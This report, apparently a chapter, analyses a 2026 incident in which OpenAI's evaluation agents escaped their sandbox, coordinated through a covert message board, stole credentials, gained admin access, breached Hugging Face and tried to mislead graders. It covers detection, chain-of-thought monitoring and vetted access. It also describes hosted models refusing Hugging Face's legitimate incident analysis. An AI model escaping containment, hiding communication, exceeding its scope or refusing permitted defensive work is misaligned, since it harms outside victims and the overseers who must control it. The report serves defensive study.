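The breach of Hugging Face tested several of these tools in a real attack. Hugging Face and the company whose agents carried out the attack have both published timelines. Most of the evidence therefore comes from two companies describing their own performance, but the timestamps are detailed enough to check some of their claims.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and entered through the systems that process uploaded datasets. They extracted secrets from a data-processing worker early on Saturday, July 11, and within a day had reached several internal clusters. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased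 research model carried out the breach with no one directing the individual steps, and the research model performed most of the activity.

### What Hugging Face noticed, and when

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, a language model was already sorting the company's anomaly alerts, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. The disclosure does not give the time of the alert, the signals involved or the number of false alerts that week.

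OpenAI's August technical report puts the first leak of a worker's secrets at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday, July 13. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an outside summary. Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion and cut off the agents less than 58 hours after the first leak.

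That is quick compared with the median of 14 days to discovery in Mandiant's cases, but slow compared with the agents. They shared the first stolen production credentials with one another 26 minutes after the leak. Once they could run their own commands on a worker, they gained administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. By the time Hugging Face cut the connection, they had copied some of its source code.

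Among the repairs listed in its disclosure, Hugging Face includes a change that makes a high-severity signal page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Evidently this had not worked reliably before, which may explain why nobody responded over the weekend.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether Hugging Face's security tools correlated their signals. The company published its fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. In its summary of the timeline, noze reports that several tools produced signals but that these were not correlated and alert severity stayed too low. A Taiwanese blogger, knightmare (2026), writes in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* that the tools did correlate some of the signals but that the result never reached the engineer on call.

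Both accounts could be right. The triage system may have connected some of the signals but given the result a low severity, so that it sat in a queue until Monday. Or it may have connected them only late in the attack. The difference matters because a company can fix a paging rule in an afternoon, while a model that fails to connect the evidence needs better logs, better searches or replacing.

A fixed severity rule that pages an analyst when a worker's account starts a privileged container, as in the earlier triage example, might have helped in either case. According to noze, such a container was created at Hugging Face at 19:53 UTC on July 11. A page then would have come almost three hours before a stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters, and 42 hours before their last action. This assumes that the company's sensors recorded the new container and that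 someone answered the page on a Saturday.

The case is weak evidence of how often language-model triage works. Catching one attack out of one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 5%. The agents were also noisy. Hugging Face said that most of their actions failed and "went nowhere" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A patient human spy might have made a few dozen careful moves, leaving much less activity to detect.

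Noise also makes defenders' work harder. In extracts from the July 27 timeline that skybrian collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes having to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new paths. The few actions that worked were hidden among the failures.

### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The company's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613, which matches the sum of the daily counts in noze's summary.

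| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up communications |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out and removing traces |

The total includes actions that Hugging Face's sensors did not detect. The 4,914 actions of the first two days came before the first leak from a worker, and many took place on other companies' systems. Hugging Face obtained much of the record from the agents' own logs, which it retrieved during its response from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over. It then matched those logs with its own. A company that could not retrieve its attacker's logs would have less evidence.

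Commercial models refused to analyse the attack code, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company's analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The claim is plausible, but Hugging Face did not time a manual investigation or report how many mistakes the models made. At one minute per action, one analyst would need about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the whole record. Reading one action from each group would take 105 hours. An experienced analyst, though, would skip most of the failed attempts.

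The agents had split their data into chunks, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, so a plain scan of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, according to noze. The investigators found the rest after they reproduced the key. If the company had revoked only the credentials found in the first scan, the rest would have remained usable. This supports the earlier advice to revoke every credential that a compromised machine could read.

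Outsiders have checked only parts of the reconstruction. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor, describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The vendor found the repositories through its monitoring during the incident, catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads span about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its understanding of the agents' actions on both companies' networks, but as OpenAI's adviser. By late November 2026, Hugging Face had not added any findings to its original disclosure.

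### What the agents reached

According to a Hugging Face statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

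The damage to the company itself was wider. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the internal messaging system and the company's private network. OpenAI also describes an agent that modified a private repository and opened a draft change, which triggered an automatic test run. Nobody merged the change, and its branch was later deleted. The review summarised by noze found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account unless the review covered only what remained after the deletion.

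None of the reported thefts involved a large set of weights. The largest file listed in OpenAI's report is a private 731-megabyte CyberGym dataset, which would take about six seconds to send at one gigabit per second. A transfer that small would not trigger an alarm set to detect a terabyte of weights leaving the network. The breach is therefore a much better test of intruder detection in a data pipeline than of the egress controls that protect weights.

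Hugging Face closed the two entry paths, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start and, according to noze, blocked its workers from reaching the cloud service that issues temporary credentials. The repairs had to happen together because the agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* recounts.

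### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI had more time than Hugging Face to stop the attack, and it had several warnings. Most of them concerned Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran a copy inside its research network so that agents could install software without a direct internet connection. The agents found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to fetch things from the internet.

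| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for services on other machines | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
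| July 4–5 | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic | Responders found that agents had administrator access, then rebuilt Artifactory; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI reports no alert | Agents returned to the internet and attacked Hugging Face |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
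| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | They contacted Hugging Face, and the companies linked the two investigations |

The alert of June 27 is the clearest case of successful detection. Two weeks before the breach, responders correctly worked out that an evaluation was using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that hacking activity is expected during a hacking test. An anomaly detector can flag a machine that is scanning its neighbours, but someone still has to decide whether the test permits it.

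The July outage gave OpenAI stronger evidence, as responders found an unauthorised permanent account and add-ons that let the agents run commands. The agents had held administrator access for about nine days. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the flaw the agents had used. These repairs were sensible for a software vulnerability but not enough against agents that would look for another one. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet.

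OpenAI then had no reported alert for eleven and a half days. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate only for the activity on OpenAI's own network. Agents attacking that network triggered the July 19 alert, and their actions played no part in the Hugging Face breach, which had ended six days earlier.

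OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered partly by luck that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether its own data was affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, while OpenAI's report dates it to July 17. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were involved. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the companies had exchanged lists of suspicious addresses and accounts at their first contact, they might have made the link three days earlier, provided Hugging Face already had the server's name by then.

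### From the alert to the shutdown

The timestamps for July 19 show what a slow response can cost even after a detector has worked.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud key store |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in Artifactory |
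| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, July 20 | Responders delete the administrator account |

The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but a more hostile intruder might have tried. This is a reason to keep the central log store under separate credentials.

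The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 was also a Sunday. Weekend staffing may help explain the delays, although OpenAI does not mention it. Round-the-clock monitoring is more important when an intruder works through the night, and these agents did not need to be cunning to benefit from a gap in monitoring.

A canary in the key store could have made the alert more convincing. An agent that reads 956 secrets will almost certainly read a decoy planted among them. OpenAI now plans to add such tripwires. On July 19 a canary would have gone off about two hours and forty minutes after the first alert, so it would mainly have confirmed the attack and sped up the decision to stop.

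Early on July 20, responders terminated six containers that the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. The same day, they cut off most of the research environment's outside connections and blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI also began rebuilding the compromised cluster and the database and storage behind it. These figures do not establish whether responders found everything.

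OpenAI also locked down weights to stop people and programs from running the research model. Nobody had reported a theft of the weights. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the model's family was shut down, and two days later OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original research locations and began replacing their encryption keys.

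On July 29, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the family still in use, with little traffic. A search based on traffic can easily miss a copy that receives few requests.

### The 30-minute rule

After the breach, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before and between its actions. Monitoring software checks this text and the agent's tool use for problems such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI had mostly used this monitoring on agents that write code for its staff, and had given less attention to research jobs such as ExploitGym. It now aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools.

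OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the security, safety and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

If this rule had applied to the alert of July 19 and both steps had taken the full half hour, staff would have paused the run at 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would do less against a quick theft. At Hugging Face, the agents shared the stolen credentials only 26 minutes after the first leak, so an alert triggered by the leak would have come too late to keep them secret. It could still have prevented almost everything the agents did with them.

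The rule is consistent with the calculation for automatic containment. If pausing an evaluation costs $10,000 and letting an attack continue costs $20 million, a pause is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.05%. Staff who cannot rule out an attack will rarely be able to put its probability below that threshold.

The effect of the new rule depends largely on what counts as a false alert. The responders knew that the port sweep of June 27 had really happened. If they could dismiss such an alert because the activity was part of a security test, the rule would not change the outcome. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised communication between separate agents and attempts by agents to get around their boundaries. Such a list would leave the person on call with less to decide and should help more than the half-hour deadline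 alone.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the breach?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. The company has not published the test behind this claim or reported that outsiders checked it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour for OpenAI.

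A monitor would have had time to raise an alarm before the breach. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon, while the first leak from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on July 11. That left more than 76 hours of suspicious activity to detect. Even if a monitor had missed the first two days, it could still have paged someone a day before the breach.

The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent as writing that the group was attacking another company with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor with access to such text can detect an attack more easily than a network sensor that records only a request to a familiar website.

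The main reason to doubt the claim is that the monitor may have benefited from hindsight. OpenAI says it used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It is unclear whether the monitor in the claim includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI tested the monitor on an attack it had already used to improve it, and the result is as poor a guide to the next attack as the scores on familiar attacks were in Zaro's experiment.

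OpenAI also doesn't report the monitor's false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every session would also have caught this breach in time. If, for example, the company ran 100,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor paged staff about one in a thousand harmless sessions, staff would receive about 100 false pages a day, each with a 30-minute deadline, in addition to the page about Artifactory.

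The method also depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions. Some of the agents tried to erase or alter their outputs during tasks to mislead the software that graded them. OpenAI found that these attempts did not affect the logs its monitors read, and saw little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Future models might be less open. An outside attacker's agents also would not send their chain of thought to the victim, so Hugging Face could not have used this method.

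The claim is probably still right in a limited sense, because OpenAI had left research jobs with much less of this monitoring than its coding agents, and extending it to them closes an obvious gap. A more convincing test would freeze the monitor, run it on incidents that played no part in its design, and report how often it paged staff during several weeks of ordinary research. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the incident's records. That finding would also be more convincing if the system were tested in this way.

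### Failures to detect and failures to escalate

Anthropic found its own incidents much later, through an audit in July 2026. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April, and the earliest activity had gone unrecognised for about three months. The company disclosed the breaches on July 30, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

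If no alert had sounded before the audit, this was a failure to detect. OpenAI's silence from July 8 to July 19 was also a failure to detect. Better sensors, chain-of-thought monitoring and canaries address such failures by giving staff alerts to respond to.

OpenAI's inaction in May and June was a failure to escalate. People had seen the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access, and by June 27 responders understood how the agents were using Artifactory. A more accurate detector would have added little to what they knew. That information needed to reach someone with the authority and inclination to stop the run. Hugging Face's quiet weekend was probably also a failure to escalate, although the dispute over correlation leaves some doubt.

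Several warnings offer less protection if staff dismiss them all for the same reason. Suppose a company gets three warnings of an attack, and staff have a 50% chance of acting on each one and stopping the attack. If the decisions are independent, the attack gets past all three only 12.5% of the time. But if everyone assumes that strange behaviour is normal in a hacking test, the three decisions will almost always be the same, and the attack will get through nearly half the time. Someone outside the research team can help by reviewing all the warnings together, including those that earlier responders closed.

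Audits catch intrusions that alerts miss, but only when they are run. If a company searches its evaluation logs for unauthorised access once a week, an intrusion that raises no alert will go unnoticed for an average of three and a half days before the next search begins. Weekly searches would have greatly shortened Anthropic's delay, but the agents at Hugging Face needed only two and a half days, which is less than that average wait.

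## Dual use and access to the strongest models

Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 attack with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, because the commercial models it tried first blocked the work. The companies behind those models restrict them because much of the knowledge needed to investigate a break-in is dual-use, meaning it would also help someone carry one out.

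### Why the skills overlap

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. To investigate one, a model must work out which flaw the code uses, what the intruder gains if it runs, and what traces it leaves. An attacker whose exploit keeps failing needs much the same analysis to repair it.

Tracing an intruder has a similar double use. In the earlier example of the data-processing worker, an investigator who learns that someone stole the worker's token will ask which machines and secrets it opens. The defender uses the answer to decide what to lock, but the intruder could use it to decide where to go next.

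In a penetration test, specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. They use the same commands as a real attacker, so a model cannot distinguish a test from an attack by the commands alone.

Some defensive work, such as sorting alerts or deciding which credentials to revoke, is of very little use to an attacker. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* therefore lets anyone use its general models to triage alerts and patch known flaws, but warns that these models may block tasks such as testing whether an exploit works. An investigation usually involves both kinds of task, often within the same hour.

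### How far attacking models have come

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold inside the network and attempts a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

No model had finished this range before Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the first version that AISI tested finished it in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range three times. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely (the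 95% confidence interval for six out of ten is about 26% to 88%), but models have clearly gone from never finishing the range to finishing it regularly.

AISI also measures the length of the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. The two newest models then exceeded that trend.

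The ranges provide little evidence about the detectors described in earlier sections, because the simulated networks have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. A model can therefore scan every machine at full speed. The results describe the danger to a company that isn't monitoring its network. AISI plans to add active defences.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it judged to be backed by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. Only a small number of the attempts succeeded. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. The attackers also had to check the model's output, which sometimes included credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret.

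Anthropic noticed the campaign in its own usage records, closed the accounts and warned the victims. These are one company's figures, and its report did not include technical traces that other defenders could search for in their logs. Still, the case shows that defenders benefit when attackers use a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can see their requests. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such record.

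AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. A long run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6, so price will not deter many attackers.

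If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. AISI cautions against using its result to predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. But a defender who gets early access to a strong closed model should probably plan on a lead of months.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

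Hugging Face's investigators began analyzing the logs with leading models accessed through commercial services. This required submitting large amounts of real attack material, including commands, exploit code and traces of the systems that had sent the agents instructions. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

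The team then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials referenced in it within the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers, count the blocked requests or estimate how much time it had lost. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* of a single US model, whereas the company's disclosure refers to several. She also credits GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the attack, but the disclosure mentions it only in connection with the later analysis.

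Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a responder in the middle of an incident needs tools that will examine malicious code and won't get the responder's account flagged. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates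 across the leading models.

GTG-1002 shows why providers cannot rely on a user's word alone. Its operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Hugging Face's investigators could truthfully have given a similar explanation. If an attacker and a defender submit the same code with the same explanation, a safeguard based only on the request has to treat them alike, so any setting that blocks 90% of such attackers will also block 90% of such defenders. To do better, a provider needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is and where they work, which vetted-access programmes collect.

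### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced its expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The current programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes:

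- Daybreak Blue offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen security requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders and lists incident response and malware analysis among its uses.
- Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, for teams that look for new flaws, write exploits or test networks.

Approved individuals and organisations can use either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires them to declare that the work is authorised. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

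In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and plans to offer it to all approved Red customers. By default, requests from other software must come from approved networks, so a stolen key is less useful.

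A company without its own access can hire one of OpenAI's partners, which include large consultancies and security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists incident response among the services these partners may offer. The partner operates the model, and the customer gets no direct access.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has offered three tiers since October 2026. The table gives its terms as of early December.

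| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on networks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

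All three tiers include Anthropic's Mythos models, and the tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. Anthropic still forbids some requests in every tier, such as requests for help with extortion or the mass destruction of data.

Defense Access requires proof of identity, a description of the applicant's security work, a second login factor, and keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer accept these keys. A red team also needs background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and evidence of its experience. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

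According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company may turn down an organisation if it cannot confirm who the applicant is or judges that a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI seems less reluctant, since its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) includes defence and law-enforcement organisations among its users.

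### Does vetted access help?

The best evidence concerns finding software flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, to find a serious flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed it. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's researchers found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also produced working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them new. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Software makers have confirmed some of these findings, but International Business Times notes that independent checks remain limited.

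Finding flaws before an attack is useful, but it differs from investigating a breach. OpenAI reports that, after attacks on US water systems, water utilities used its help to review their code and develop fixes without interrupting the water supply. It did not report how many utilities took part or how they would have managed without that help. Its count of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces measures demand rather than benefit.

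Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue fixes the gap that Hugging Face's responders met. This may be true, but OpenAI's published figures do not settle it. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced attack techniques:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
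|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on this test because it removes only the filters that block some requests, while the model itself is trained to decline others. Hugging Face attributed its failed requests to the providers' safeguards but did not specify whether filters or training caused them, so Blue might have solved most of its problem or very little of it. The test also asks models to create attacks, whereas the investigators needed to understand one that had already happened. A refusal rate for real incident logs would be much more informative, and a company can measure this rate for itself by submitting the logs of an old attack with and without special access.

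Fewer safeguards also create a risk for the defender, because an agent that readily attacks systems may attack the wrong one. In OpenAI's tests without its usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond its permitted scope in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. An agent that only reads copied logs doesn't need access to other systems, so a company can avoid most of this risk by withholding that access.

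### Choosing a model before an emergency

A defender can use a hosted model with ordinary safeguards, apply for vetted access, or run an open-weight model in-house.

| | Hosted, ordinary safeguards | Hosted, vetted access | Open-weight, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong general models | The same, plus specialised security models | Four to seven months behind in AISI's attack tests |
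| Refusals | Likely with real attack code | Fewer, but some remain | Few |
| Confidentiality of logs | The provider receives them | The provider receives them and may have to keep them | They stay inside the company |
| Readiness in an emergency | Immediate, until a request is blocked | Good if the company applied in advance | Good if the company installed and tested it in advance |

Capability probably matters least of the four for reading logs. AISI measured how well models attack rather than how well they investigate, but Hugging Face completed its analysis with GLM-5.2, which was about a month old. It may be worth seeking access to the strongest models to analyze an unfamiliar exploit or malware that hides its purpose.

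Refusals do more harm than one would expect from their average rate. If each request has a 2% chance of refusal, an investigation that needs 100 requests has an 87% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98^100). Refusals will also cluster around the records with the most attack code. A 1% refusal rate would leave about 63 of Hugging Face's roughly 6,280 groups of actions unread, and these might well include the exploit that let the intruder in. Software that sends logs to a model should therefore report refused records as unread, never as harmless.

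Incident logs often contain working passwords and keys, which a company should remove, or at least revoke, before sending the logs to a provider. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. An in-house model avoids sharing the logs with a provider, but it should run on machines that the intruder cannot reach. It should also have no internet access and no power to change anything, because its developer might have hidden a backdoor in the weights.

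Vetted access is hard to arrange during an attack. Hugging Face did not notice the first leak when it happened, but even if it had applied at that moment for a tier with a two-day approval target, approval would have arrived with less than ten hours of the attack left. After approval, an administrator at a large customer still has to turn on access for the right people. If a company adds colleagues to help in a crisis and exceeds Anthropic's user limit for its Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose that access until it removes someone. A security firm that works for clients needs a further approval, which takes about a week.

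These choices work well together. A company can keep an open-weight model ready for raw attack material, reserve vetted access for the hardest questions, and use ordinary hosted models for routine alerts. It should rehearse with all of them, because an in-house model that nobody has loaded since it was installed may fail during a breach, and a provider can change its safeguards between rehearsals.

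### Who should have access?

OpenAI has argued for wide access, saying it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to CyberScoop. Small organisations may gain the most from it, because they face many of the same attackers as large ones but have fewer specialists. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Some researchers want OpenAI to go further. According to The Vanguard USA, they complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

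The opposing argument is that vetting will fail sooner or later, so fewer people should have the strongest models. If each approved user has an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 7% for 75 users and 86% for 2,000.

The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview tests this argument. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of major companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the companies were meant to find and fix flaws before similar models reached malicious users. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people was using the model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed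 on April 22 that it was investigating a report of access through the systems of a contractor that helped it develop models. It had found no sign that the problem extended to its own systems.

The incident supports the prediction that access will leak even when the official list of users is very short. It is weaker evidence that vetting customers fails, because the access reportedly came through a supplier to Anthropic rather than a company it had approved. Having fewer Glasswing members would not have closed that route, but controls on contractors' accounts might have, as might a canary or an alarm for unfamiliar users in the contractor's systems.

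A leak of access is also easier to repair than a leak of weights, because the provider can cut off the account. The damage then depends on how quickly the provider notices the leak. If a key expires after seven days and is stolen at a random moment, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average. The leaked xAI key still worked after 59 days. But an attack can take less than three and a half days, so short-lived keys have to be combined with monitoring.

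The case for wide access is strong for breach investigations in particular. An attacker already has the exploit found in a victim's logs, so explaining it usually gives away less than writing a new one. However, an attacker could submit a failed exploit, claim to have found it in a log and ask why it did not work. A provider could reduce this risk by letting vetted responders ask what an attack did but refusing requests to improve it, although it will sometimes be hard to tell the two kinds of request apart.

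Supporters of open weights see them as protection against dependence on a provider. Delangue argues that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. AISI agrees that open models can run privately and that no provider can change or withdraw them once they are in use. But it warns that attackers benefit from this permanence too. Anyone can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor private use, and a developer cannot recall a model after discovering that it is dangerous. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but trying again a few times got past the refusals.

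Both sides are right about models that already exist, but a defender deciding whether to use a model faces a different choice from a developer deciding whether to release one. GLM-5.2 is available to attackers whether or not Hugging Face uses it, so a defender who avoids it gives up a useful tool and gains no safety. A developer deciding whether to release a much stronger model has to consider what attackers would gain, and cannot reverse the release. The Hugging Face episode is therefore a good argument for defenders using models that are already available, but it is weak evidence on whether developers should release much stronger ones.

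None of these policies on outside access would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents behind it were OpenAI's own, running in an internal test. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model.

### Monitoring staff

Companies can also use intrusion-detection tools to monitor employees. A company whose triage system searches internal messages, as Anthropic's CLUE does, could use a similar search to find out who has been talking to a journalist, a regulator or a union.

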